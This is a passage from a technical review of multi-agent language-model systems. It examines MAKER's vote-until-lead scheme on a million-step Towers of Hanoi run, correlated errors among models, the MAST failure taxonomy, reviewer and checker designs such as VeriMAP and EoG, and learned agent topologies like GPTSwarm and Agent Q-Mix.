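3. The program discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
4. More agents answer the same question until one answer has k more votes than any other. The program then passes the winning position to the agents for the next move.

No agent reads the earlier moves, so the text it has to deal with doesn't grow as the run goes on. Votes count together only if the answers match exactly, which is one reason for making the subtasks so small. If each agent had to produce m moves in a row, agents would rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the expected cost would rise by a factor of about 1/p^(m − 1), where p is now the chance that a single move is right. With p = 0.99, giving each agent 10 moves adds only 9% to the cost, but 100 moves multiply it by 2.7 and 1,000 moves by about 23,000. (This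 assumes that accuracy per move stays the same in longer answers, which Meyerson and colleagues doubt.)

Long answers are discarded because confused agents tend to write a lot. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. At step 539,011, one agent treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It found three "legal" moves when there should have been exactly one, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. The expected cost of a run is proportional to 1/v, where v is the share of answers that pass, so discarding 10% of answers raises the cost by about 11%.

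### Voting until one answer leads by k

This rule's reliability is easiest to calculate when there are two possible answers. Each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, and voting stops when one answer leads by k votes.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains w wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, and this ratio doesn't depend on w. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, which gives

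chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps, the chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power s. The table shows the result for p = 0.99 and the puzzle's 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
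| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each increase of 1 in k, the required lead in votes, makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the average number of votes per move only from 3.1 to 4.1. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a hundred times longer would need a lead of 5 for the same 99% chance of finishing without an error.

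Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, which was wrong on 0.22% of moves in their preliminary test, and a voting lead of 3. The formula gives these settings a 99% chance of a perfect run, and the actual run was perfect. Without voting, single-move agents with the same error rate would have a 57% chance of finishing eight disks and an 11% chance of finishing ten. By this estimate, dividing the puzzle into moves gets a small model about as far as reasoning models got alone, and the further gain comes from voting.

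### What the run would cost with other models

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a sample of moves and used it to project the cost of a 95% chance of success. All the cost figures are estimates based on October 2025 prices.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Errors per move | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | $0.20 | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
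| GPT-4.1 mini | $1.60 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | $4.40 | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Qwen-3 | $0.60 | 23.4% | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | $1.70 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi K2 | $3.00 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.40 | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | $0.06 | 100% | none | impossible |

The cheapest model was gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, even though it made 16 times as many errors as GPT-4.1 mini. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable for millions of calls. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors than GPT-4.1 mini, but its projected cost was more than twice as high. For a task made of very easy steps, extra votes from a cheap model can therefore cost less than using a more capable one.

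The choice of model still mattered a great deal. GPT-4.1 nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini, but its projected run costs 12 times as much because it needs more votes. Llama 3.2 3B got every sampled move wrong, which voting cannot fix. The experiment is good evidence that strict structure can let a cheap model finish a task that stronger models failed when working alone. But it covers only one puzzle, and the results for models working alone come from earlier research, so compute was not matched between the two.

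### When the voters share an error

Whether voting works depends on how a model's errors are spread across moves, not just on its average error rate. If the model has a 1% chance of error on every move, voting removes nearly all the errors. A model that is always wrong on 1% of the moves and always right on the rest has the same average, but every copy votes for the wrong answer on about 10,500 moves of the puzzle, so voting can't correct them.

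Extra votes make the result worse when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that the right answer then loses almost surely as the number of independent votes grows. Under MAKER's voting rule, a right answer with a 40% chance per vote against a single rival wins 23% of the time if the winner must lead by 3 votes, and 2% of the time if it must lead by 10. A million-step run would probably fail if even one step were like this.

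Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves. The model got no move wrong in both runs. This is encouraging, but each run contained only about 22 errors. Even if each error had a 10% chance of recurring, about one in ten such tests would show no repeats.

Some shared errors appeared in the full run. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. They were both wrong on many more when the length limit was generous and a program repaired badly formatted answers. Discarding long and malformed answers reduced these shared errors, and that reduction mattered more than the small improvement in the average error rate.

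The hardest move, step 10,241, took 18 votes. The right answer was to move disk 2, but some agents read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and placed disk 13 on it. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for this illegal move between two candidates and may have helped the right answer win. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes MAKER's voting as random redundancy, as opposed to a deterministic check. A few lines of code that tested whether a move was legal would have rejected both wrong candidates.

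### How correlated model errors are

The usual way to express the effect of shared errors is an effective number of votes. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, then n voters are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, eight attempts at a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 votes. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a thousand voters at a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten.

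This formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates but doesn't by itself show whether the majority is right. *Odds Law* distinguishes two cases. If shared conditions make the voters less accurate but never more likely to be wrong than right, a large enough committee still reaches the right answer, though it needs more voters to do so. If some situations make most voters wrong at once, the committee fails in those situations however large it is.

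*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models bad situations as a shared failure that affects nine voters at once. Suppose, using invented rates, that a shared failure occurs in 5% of cases and makes each voter wrong 80% of the time. Otherwise, each voter is wrong 10% of the time. A single voter is then wrong in 13.5% of cases. Nine independent voters with that error rate would reach a wrong majority in 0.4% of cases, but the shared failure raises this to 5%. Adding more voters wouldn't help, because almost all the remaining errors come from the shared failure.

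Copies of one model can be strongly correlated. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models stood in for individual voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs represented the worst-served group of voters no better than one run did. Giving the copies different instructions may not help. *Model Capability Dominates* describes an attempt to make errors more varied by telling some voting models to try small cases first and others to work backwards, and concludes that this doesn't work. The accuracy of a single attempt mattered much more. This result casts doubt on a proposal by Meyerson and colleagues to reduce shared errors by rewording the prompt, although rewording a question is a different intervention from changing the mathematical strategy.

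Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
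| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the link between accuracy and agreement gives little reason to expect newer models to err more independently.

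However, random choice is a low baseline. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had studied separately would pick the same wrong option more often than chance. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much for a vote.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three different models that were each right about 82% of the time when deciding how events had turned out. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 91% of the time. The actual vote did worse, and the errors of every pair of models had a correlation above 0.5. The models often failed on the same question because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Replacing one of the models wouldn't help when all of them read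 the same bad source.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group collectively knows the answers. If the questions had four options each, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

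### Steps without one answer, and plans made in advance

MAKER's voting also works only when answers can match. Two agents that each write a good paragraph will almost never write the same one, so neither paragraph would get a second vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could group answers with the same meaning. That would extend voting to more tasks, but the model could make mistakes in grouping, and voting still wouldn't be a sensible way to choose between two defensible plans.

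The puzzle avoids this difficulty because the researchers supplied the method. Every agent's prompt contained the same rule: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. With this rule, each step has exactly one correct move, and the division into steps is fixed before the run starts. Cognizant describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan". The customer-service tasks discussed earlier can't be divided in advance like this.

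In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let agents decide how to break up the task themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals and on the answers. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied five-digit numbers correctly every time and six-digit numbers 95% of the time, better than a single agent. But multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways to split it up, so this result doesn't show that agents could find a good way to break up something like a software project.

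## Checks by other agents, tests and program code

When agents can't vote on a piece of work, such as a program or a design, the system needs another way to check that it is good enough to pass on. Another agent can read it, a test can run it, or fixed program code can compare it with a rule or a record. These checks use different information, so they catch different errors.

### What each kind of checker can see

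| Checker | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing agent | The text in its prompt, including what the text means | Requirements missing from its prompt, and errors its own model would also make |
| Executable test | What the output does when it runs | Any case the author of the test didn't include |
| Fixed program code | Exact values, formats, the order of steps, the number of attempts | Anything that needs judgement, and mistakes in its own rules |

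ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company, wrote a chess program that passed every review but accepted illegal moves. Cemri, Pan and colleagues found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) that the reviewing agents had made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. A test that tried to move a rook diagonally could have exposed the fault, but it would not show whether the program handled other rules, such as castling, correctly.

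Fixed code is best at catching simple, frequent errors. *MASLab* (2025) analysed failures of AgentVerse, a system that first prompts a model to list a set number of agents in a set format. With a small Qwen model, format errors caused 22% of the failures on science questions and 57% on mathematics problems. This was an unusually bad case, but a short program can detect every such error and prompt the model to try again.

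Agents do not necessarily check the work that other agents hand them. In a forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents in a chain produced a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received was substantial.

### Fourteen failure modes in recorded runs

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent systems to find out how often missing or faulty checks cause failures. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines. Experts read more than 150 of them, noted what went wrong and sorted their notes into 14 failure modes, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

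Three annotators tested the definitions by independently labelling 15 traces in three rounds of five. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The first round gave only 0.24, so they rewrote the definitions. The next two rounds gave 0.92 and 0.84. The study's main agreement figure of 0.88 matches the average of these two rounds, so it seems to be based on ten traces. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that the experts had not used to develop the list.

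OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the remaining traces. With examples in its prompt, its agreement with the experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 83% of the failures it reported were correct. Cemri and colleagues have since released 1,642 traces, which a model labelled with the kind of failure but not the step that caused it.

The table shows each mode's share of all failures in the April 2025 version of the study. One run can contain several failures.

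| Group | Failure mode | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues (41.8%) | Repeats steps | 17.1 |
| | Disobeys the task specification | 11.0 |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 9.8 |
| | Loses the conversation history | 3.3 |
| | Disobeys its role | 0.5 |
| Misalignment between agents (36.9%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 14.0 |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 11.7 |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.2 |
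| | Restarts the conversation | 2.3 |
| | Withholds information | 1.7 |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 0.2 |
| Task verification (21.3%) | Stops too early | 7.8 |
| | Checks nothing, or only part | 6.8 |
| | Checks incorrectly | 6.7 |

Missing, partial or wrong verification accounts for 13.5% of failures, or 22.8% according to a diagram in the same version, which gives different shares for all 14 modes. Neither figure shows how many failures better checks could prevent. If a later check misses an agent's early mistake, MAST classifies the failure under the original mistake, so checking could probably help more than these shares suggest.

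The names of the failure categories also make the arrangement of agents look more responsible than the data can show. Repeating steps and acting against one's own reasoning together make up 31% of the failures, and a single agent can do both. Cemri and colleagues didn't run a single agent on the same tasks, so they can't say how many of these failures came from using several agents.

The share of failures attributed to each cause also depends heavily on which systems are studied and how the causes are defined. Agents ignored another agent's input in 0.2% of MAST failures, but ignored a partner's plan in 42% of the failed CooperBench runs that researchers read. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy, allows several labels per failure because causes often interact. It covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show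 how often the same behaviour is harmless.

### Before and after a change to the system

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether changing the system would help when the model (GPT-4o) and the user's request stayed the same. They tried two changes to ChatDev, which had to write small programs such as chess, Sudoku and Tic-Tac-Toe. The first made the agents' role descriptions clearer. The second added a step that checked the program against the overall goal of the task, on top of the existing code checks.

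The study gives the gains as 9.4 and 15.6 points, and ChatDev's failure rate before the changes as 75%. Together these imply the following scores:

| Version of ChatDev | Programs correct (%) | Still failing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Clearer roles | 34.4 | 65.6 |
| Extra check of the goal | 40.6 | 59.4 |

The study elsewhere gives the original score as 33.3%. From that baseline, the extra check would raise the score to 48.9%, and about half the programs would still fail.

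The percentages in the table are consistent with a set of 32 programs, of which 8, 11 and 13 were correct. If each program was written once, the extra check added only five correct programs. Cemri and colleagues describe the improvements as statistically significant, but a gain of five in 32 could be due to chance even if the new check never broke a working program (p = 0.06). Adding the check also changed the topology, so the result doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of adding another step.

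They also changed a second system, AG2, and report that scores improved only marginally on tasks where they were already good. They argue from these cases that failures often come from a system's design and that better models won't be enough to remove them. The experiments support the claim about design but provide little evidence about better models, because none of them used one.

### Reviewers who agree with each other

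A controlled experiment on engineering simulations shows more clearly what each checker adds. In finite element analysis, a program calculates how an object deforms by dividing it into small pieces and solving the equations for all of them together. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked teams of agents to write such programs for a square plate fixed along its left edge. In the first task, the right edge moves by 10 cm. In the second, it moves sideways, which shears the plate. The third task adds a hole in the middle, and the fourth requires calculating the shear stress.

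A coder writes the program, an executor runs it and reports errors, and a critic reviews it. The executor is ordinary Python code, so it tests the program by running it. Some teams also had a second critic with the same instructions, or a "rebuttal" agent meant to argue with the critic. Tian and Zhang ran seven teams 40 times on each of the four tasks, for a total of 1,120 runs, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and a limit of 12 turns.

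The results on the second task show how little a successful run can mean:

| Team | Correct runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Coder and executor | 0 |
| Coder, executor and critic | 6 |
| Coder, executor and two critics | 4 |
| Coder, executor, critic and rebuttal agent | 10 |

With only a coder and an executor, the code always ran but was always wrong. When the first version ran, the coder almost always left it unchanged. The usual mistake, describing the moving or fixed edges incorrectly, doesn't cause an error message. A critic can spot this kind of mistake because it compares the code with the task.

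The rise from zero to six correct runs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the three larger teams could be. Tian and Zhang conclude that a redundant second critic reduces success, which on this task meant two fewer correct runs. They describe a plausible cause. In some conversations, after the executor reported that the code ran and the first critic approved it, the second critic repeated the approval, which used up turns without testing anything new.

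On the two tasks with a hole, only the coder, executor and critic produced any plots that looked right, two out of 40 on each task. None of them passed a check of the physics. The paper's abstract credits this team with physically correct solutions, which conflicts with that result. In one program, the agents calculated stress σ from strain ε (the local deformation) with this formula:

σ = 2Eν/(1 − ν²) × ε + E/(1 + ν) × tr(ε) I

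The correct formula for a thin plate is

σ = E/(1 + ν) × ε + Eν/(1 − ν²) × tr(ε) I

Here E is the stiffness of the material, ν measures how much it narrows when stretched, tr(ε) is the sum of the strains in the two directions, and I is the identity matrix. The agents had in effect swapped the two coefficients and doubled one of them. With the task's value of ν = 0.3, this makes the shear stress 14% too low for the same deformation. The program still runs without errors, and the plot can look right. A test with a known answer, such as a plate under pure shear, would have revealed the mistake.

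The rebuttal agent rarely challenged the critic. In the failed runs of the first task, it agreed with the critic 39 of the 43 times it spoke. The critic raised 16 false alarms about correct code, and the rebuttal agent endorsed 14 of them.

Tian and Zhang suggest that this agreement comes from fundamental properties of language models. But they prompted the rebuttal agent to disagree with the critic and also to "generate a common solution" with it, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the agreement. They also tested only one old model.

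On the second task, this agent made five substantive suggestions in the team with an executor, all after the executor had reported an error. An agent may find it easier to disagree when it has a concrete failure to explain. In *Adversarial Review*, the critic instead audits a reviewer's comments before the coding agent acts on them. That could stop false alarms like the 16 above, if the critic doesn't just agree with the reviewer.

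GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rates are badly out of date, but much of what newer models produce still fails physics tests. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 designed multi-part objects. None of their first attempts passed the full finite element test, and the best configuration met only about 20% of the requirements on average.

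### Harsher reviews and a second model

Design documents are harder to test because they can't be run. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) compared 12 arrangements of agents for designing eight pieces of software, from a link shortener to a billing system. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs. The study reports 520 runs, although 12 arrangements, eight tasks and five repetitions make 480.

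Two Claude models and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored every design from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria. The overall score gives each Claude model's scores twice the weight of GPT-OSS 120B's.

| Arrangement | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer that demands rewrites | 4.64 | $0.43 |
| Reviewer from another model | 4.61 | $0.27 |
| Three specialist reviewers | 4.55 | $0.18 |
| One attempt, no review | 4.51 | $0.08 |
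| Reviewer from the same model | 4.49 | $0.42 |
| Reviewer that accepts or rejects | 4.43 | $0.20 |
| Three designs, simple merge | 3.75 | $0.34 |

A reviewer from the same model cost five times as much as a single attempt and didn't improve the score. Replacing it with GPT-OSS raised the score by 0.11 points, a small but statistically significant gain. GPT-OSS was also one of the judges, so it might have favoured designs that followed its own advice. But scores from all three judges rose by similar amounts, between 0.10 and 0.12 points, which makes this bias a less likely explanation. The study tested only one pair of models.

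The top-scoring reviewer played an impatient senior architect who told the designer to redo weak sections from scratch. Kanamarlapudi and K attribute its lead over the accept-or-reject reviewer entirely to the reviewer's prompt. But they also changed the designer's instructions, and the cost per run more than doubled. In 75% of runs, the architect had not accepted the design after five rounds, so its verdict was little help in deciding when to stop.

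In the study's published scores, only Claude Opus 4.6 ranked this arrangement first, although the study states that all three judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked it second and GPT-OSS ranked it fourth, and both ranked the reviewer from another model first. The evidence for using a second model therefore seems at least as strong as the evidence for using a harsh prompt.

No human or test confirmed any of these scores. A model that judges a design document has the same weaknesses as a reviewing agent, because it can give a high score to text that sounds thorough whether or not the system would work. The judges also agreed much less about the better designs than about the merged ones, so small differences near the top of the table are weak evidence about quality.

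The merged designs failed by a much wider margin. The merging agent read about 25,000 tokens and wrote only 4,200 to 5,200. In one case it dropped a whole section on error handling, much as agents at merge points dropped tagged requirements in AgentCollabBench. Most of the study's estimated effect of arrangement comes from these failures. The choice of arrangement explains 64% of the variation in scores across all 12 arrangements, but 14.5% when the three that merge designs are excluded.

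*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) combines adversarial prompts with a second model to find software defects. Agents must try to disprove each reported defect before it can advance, and some reviewers start without seeing the earlier discussion. A model from another family then criticises the remaining reports. The method responds to the many plausible but wrong reports that software maintainers receive.

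### Checks that the planner writes in advance

A reviewer often doesn't know what the next agent needs. In a system that summarises documents, for example, an agent might extract the right section but return it as plain text when the next program expects labelled fields. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, address this with VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes the checks before any other agent starts:

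1. The planner divides the task into subtasks, draws the dependencies between them, and gives every input and output a name and a format.
2. For each subtask, it writes checks in Python where a program can test the result and in plain language where a reviewing agent has to judge it.
3. A cheaper model carries out the subtask. It reads its own instructions and inputs but not the overall task.
4. The output moves on only if it passes every check. If it fails, the model tries again with the error messages, for up to three attempts by default.
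5. If the subtask still fails, the planner reads the trace and writes a new plan. By default the system stops after five rounds of planning.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single agent that uses the planner's model and the same tools, and with a multi-agent system whose reviewer checks each result only against the subtask's instructions. GPT-4o mini carries out the subtasks in both multi-agent systems. BigCodeBench-Hard contains difficult programming tasks, and Olympiads contains competition mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage each system solved.

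| Planner's model | Method | BigCodeBench-Hard | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Single agent | 36.5 | 40.8 |
| | Generic reviewer | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| | VeriMAP | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| o3 | Single agent | 39.2 | 58.6 |
| | Generic reviewer | 28.4 | 56.9 |
| | VeriMAP | 40.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single agent | 27.8 | 34.2 |
| | Generic reviewer | 22.2 | 38.1 |
| | VeriMAP | 32.4 | 47.7 |

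Xu and colleagues highlight gains over a single agent of 4.05 points on BigCodeBench-Hard with GPT-4.1 and 9.8 points on Olympiads with o3. With GPT-4.1, the gain on Olympiads is only 0.4 points.

The comparison with the generic reviewer is better evidence about the checks, because both systems plan, delegate and verify. With GPT-4.1 as planner, VeriMAP scores about 12 points higher on both benchmarks. Replanning also helps more when the checks are specific. Without it, VeriMAP scored 31.1% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 32.0% on Olympiads, and replanning raised each score by more than nine points. In the system with the generic reviewer, replanning added nothing on BigCodeBench-Hard and 5.4 points on Olympiads.

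Those extra attempts also weaken the comparison with a single agent. VeriMAP scored below the GPT-4.1 agent on both benchmarks until it could replan, and Xu and colleagues didn't match the two systems' compute. A single agent that could also start again after a failed test might have closed some of the gap.

VeriMAP did worse than a single agent on some easier tasks. With o3 as planner, it scored 89.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while o3 alone scored 95.5%. On questions that require a search through news articles, VeriMAP with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.6%, compared with 84.4% for Claude alone. Almost all the checks on the news questions were in plain language, whereas most checks on BigCodeBench-Hard were in Python. That fits the idea that checks in code are more reliable, but VeriMAP had a 9.8-point lead on the same news questions with GPT-4.1.

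If a planner misinterprets the task, the checks it writes can contain the same error. A subtask's result then passes because it matches the planner's mistaken instructions.

### Moving control out of the model

Good checks don't help if an agent doesn't run them or stops too soon. In MAST, repeating steps, not recognising when to stop and stopping too early together account for 35% of failures. Fixed code can prevent at least some of these failures by keeping a list of what is done and what remains.

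Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, built such a system, called EoG, to find the causes of failures in online services. They compared it with ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls and decide for themselves what to look at next. EoG leaves the model only the judgement about one service at a time:

1. The controller, an ordinary program, puts every service with an alert on a list.
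2. It takes one service from the list and fetches that service's logs and measurements, along with messages about its neighbours.
3. The model labels the service as healthy, a symptom, an origin of the problem, or inconclusive. It can also suggest other services to examine.
4. The controller records the label. If the label has changed, it notifies the neighbouring services and puts them back on the list.
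5. The investigation ends when the list is empty or the budget runs out. The controller then picks out the origins that no other origin explains.

Suppose a flash sale sends too many requests through a website's front end, and the database at the far end runs out of memory. An agent that looks only at the database would probably call it the origin, and the operators would restart it without addressing the traffic. In EoG, messages from the other services make the model re-examine the database and label it a symptom. If the model keeps changing a service's label, the controller marks that service inconclusive so that the relabelling can't continue indefinitely.

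The ReAct agents were often right in one run and wrong in the next. The best one, which used Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in at least one run on 89% of the test scenarios, in most runs on 74%, and in every run on only 51%. When Jha and colleagues arranged the same information so that the investigation led from symptoms to causes, the share of scenarios solved in most runs rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model.

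EoG raised the average F1 score for majority success to seven times that of the ReAct agents. F1 combines the share of true causes found with the share of named causes that are true. A baseline near 74% cannot rise sevenfold, so if the two measures are on a similar scale, much of the average gain must come from agents that started with very low scores.

The result also doesn't isolate the effect of moving control into code, because EoG changes the order of investigation, limits how much evidence the model reads at once and lets the model revise earlier labels. The reordering experiment suggests that order accounts for part of the gain. The controller still depends on the tool that fetches evidence, so it misses any important log that the tool leaves out.

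### Where a check would have saved the image

In the deployment pipeline, a configuration manager names a verified image, a security auditor names another, and the engineer's manifest leaves out the verified one. A developer could put a check at any of these points:

| Where | Check | Would it catch the lost image? |
|---|---|---|
| After the manager | Code looks up the image on the list of verified images | No, because the manager named the right image |
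| After the auditor | Code compares the auditor's image with the manager's | Yes |
| After the engineer | Test that the manifest is valid | No |
| After the engineer | Trial run on a test server | Only if the wrong image fails or behaves differently |
| After the engineer | Agent reviews the manifest alone | No, because the manifest looks complete |
| After the engineer | Agent reviews the manifest and both messages | Perhaps |
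| After the engineer | Code compares the manifest's image with the manager's | Yes |
| On the servers | Code refuses any image not on the list | Yes, unless the wrong image is on the list too |

Reliable checks all have a record of the right image that doesn't depend on the engineer repeating it. An agent that reviews only the manifest doesn't have the requirement, and neither does anyone else after the merge. If it also reads both messages, it has much the same information as the engineer had and may overlook the same line. It would probably do better with a different model and an instruction to match each hard requirement to a line in the manifest.

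VeriMAP's checks might not catch this error. The planner writes them before the manager names an image, and according to Xu and colleagues, the verifier applies them to the output of one subtask. A check could require the manifest to contain an image without specifying which one. To catch the error, the developer would have to give the check access to the manager's output or have a controller like EoG's store the image when the manager names it.

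Comparing the two messages early saves the engineer from writing a manifest that someone will reject. But it can't catch a requirement that disappears later without any conflict, as the private registry rule did in the recorded run. A developer who adds only one check should therefore check the finished manifest. That check takes little work, but it may reject a correct manifest that writes the image's name in another form, and it will approve the wrong image if the manager verified the wrong one.

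## Letting an algorithm choose the connections

The best links between agents differ from task to task, but a topology fixed in advance uses the same links for every task. In MAFBench, for example, the all-to-all network was the most reliable at reaching consensus but did badly when many agents had to pair up. Even within one benchmark, an easy question may need one agent and a hard question several. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for a good topology, either once for each type of task or separately for each question.

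### Raising and lowering the odds of a link

Much of this work goes back to GPTSwarm, a system that Zhuge and colleagues published in 2024. It gives every possible link a probability and adjusts the probabilities in a loop:

1. Draw a graph at random, including each link with its current probability.
2. Run the agents on a task with that graph and score the result.
3. After a good result, raise the probability of the links in the graph and lower the others. After a bad result, do the opposite.
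4. Repeat with more tasks, then keep the links with high probabilities.

Take a planner, a coder and a reviewer, with messages that only travel forward. There are three possible links, and each starts at 50%. For each link, the program stores a number s, which sets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). After a run, it updates s:

change in s = learning rate × (result − recent average) × (x − p)

Here x is 1 if the graph included the link and 0 if it didn't. Subtracting the recent average result makes the learning steadier. Suppose the program draws a graph with two of the links, recent runs succeeded 60% of the time, and the learning rate is 1. If the run succeeds, s changes by 1 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 for each link in the graph, and p rises from 50% to 55%.

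| Link | In the graph? | p before | p after a success | p after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner to coder | Yes | 50% | 55% | 43% |
| Coder to reviewer | Yes | 50% | 55% | 43% |
| Planner to reviewer | No | 50% | 45% | 57% |

Both links in the graph get the same credit, even if the reviewer contributed nothing. It takes many runs to distinguish a useful link from one that happened to be present, and each run requires a full multi-agent conversation.

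### Agents that choose their own links

GPTSwarm learns one set of probabilities for a whole set of tasks. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, instead let each agent choose how to connect in every round. It has six options:

- work alone and send nothing
- broadcast to all the others
- ask one other agent
- gather messages from all the others
- pass its output to the next agent to verify
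- debate with one partner, with messages in both directions

A team has two specialists, such as maths solvers, and an analyst that looks for errors. A small neural network, separate from the language model, uses the question, the agent's role, the messages so far and the tokens used to estimate the value of each of the agent's options. Each agent takes its highest-valued option, and the program turns the three choices into a graph. The agents exchange messages over this graph and then choose again. After two rounds (three for mathematics), a final agent reads everything and answers.

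The network learns from a reward for each run. With GPT-OSS 120B, the reward is

1.25 × accuracy − 0.10 × (tokens used / 10,000)

with the token penalty capped at 0.10. A correct answer that took 4,000 tokens earns 1.21, and one that took 50,000 earns 1.15. Saving tokens therefore only pays when it hardly affects accuracy.

During training, a second network combines the agents' values into one value for the team. It is designed so that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's, which means that when each agent picks its own best option, together they get the combination with the highest team value. But an agent's ranking of its options can't depend on what the others choose in the same round. For example, if a team does best when exactly one of two solvers broadcasts, no matter which, the network can't represent those values exactly.

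Jiang and colleagues trained on 15 examples for each of three subjects. The table shows percentages with GPT-OSS 120B, and the last four benchmarks are competition mathematics. AutoGen is a widely used framework for multi-agent conversations.

| Benchmark | One direct prompt | Fixed debate | AutoGen | Agent Q-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90 | 90 | 95 | 98 |
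| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 74 | 79 | 81 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 | 23 | 30 | 53 | 63 |
| AIME 2026 | 20 | 37 | 70 | 60 |
| HMMT 2025 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 53 |
| Beyond-AIME | 18 | 28 | 37 | 42 |
| Average | 49 | 55 | 69 | 73 |

With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Agent Q-Mix averaged 67%, compared with 53% for one prompt and 54% for debate. Many of its leads are small in absolute terms. On HMMT, it solved 16 of 30 problems and AutoGen solved 13. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, it correctly answered four more than the next-best framework.

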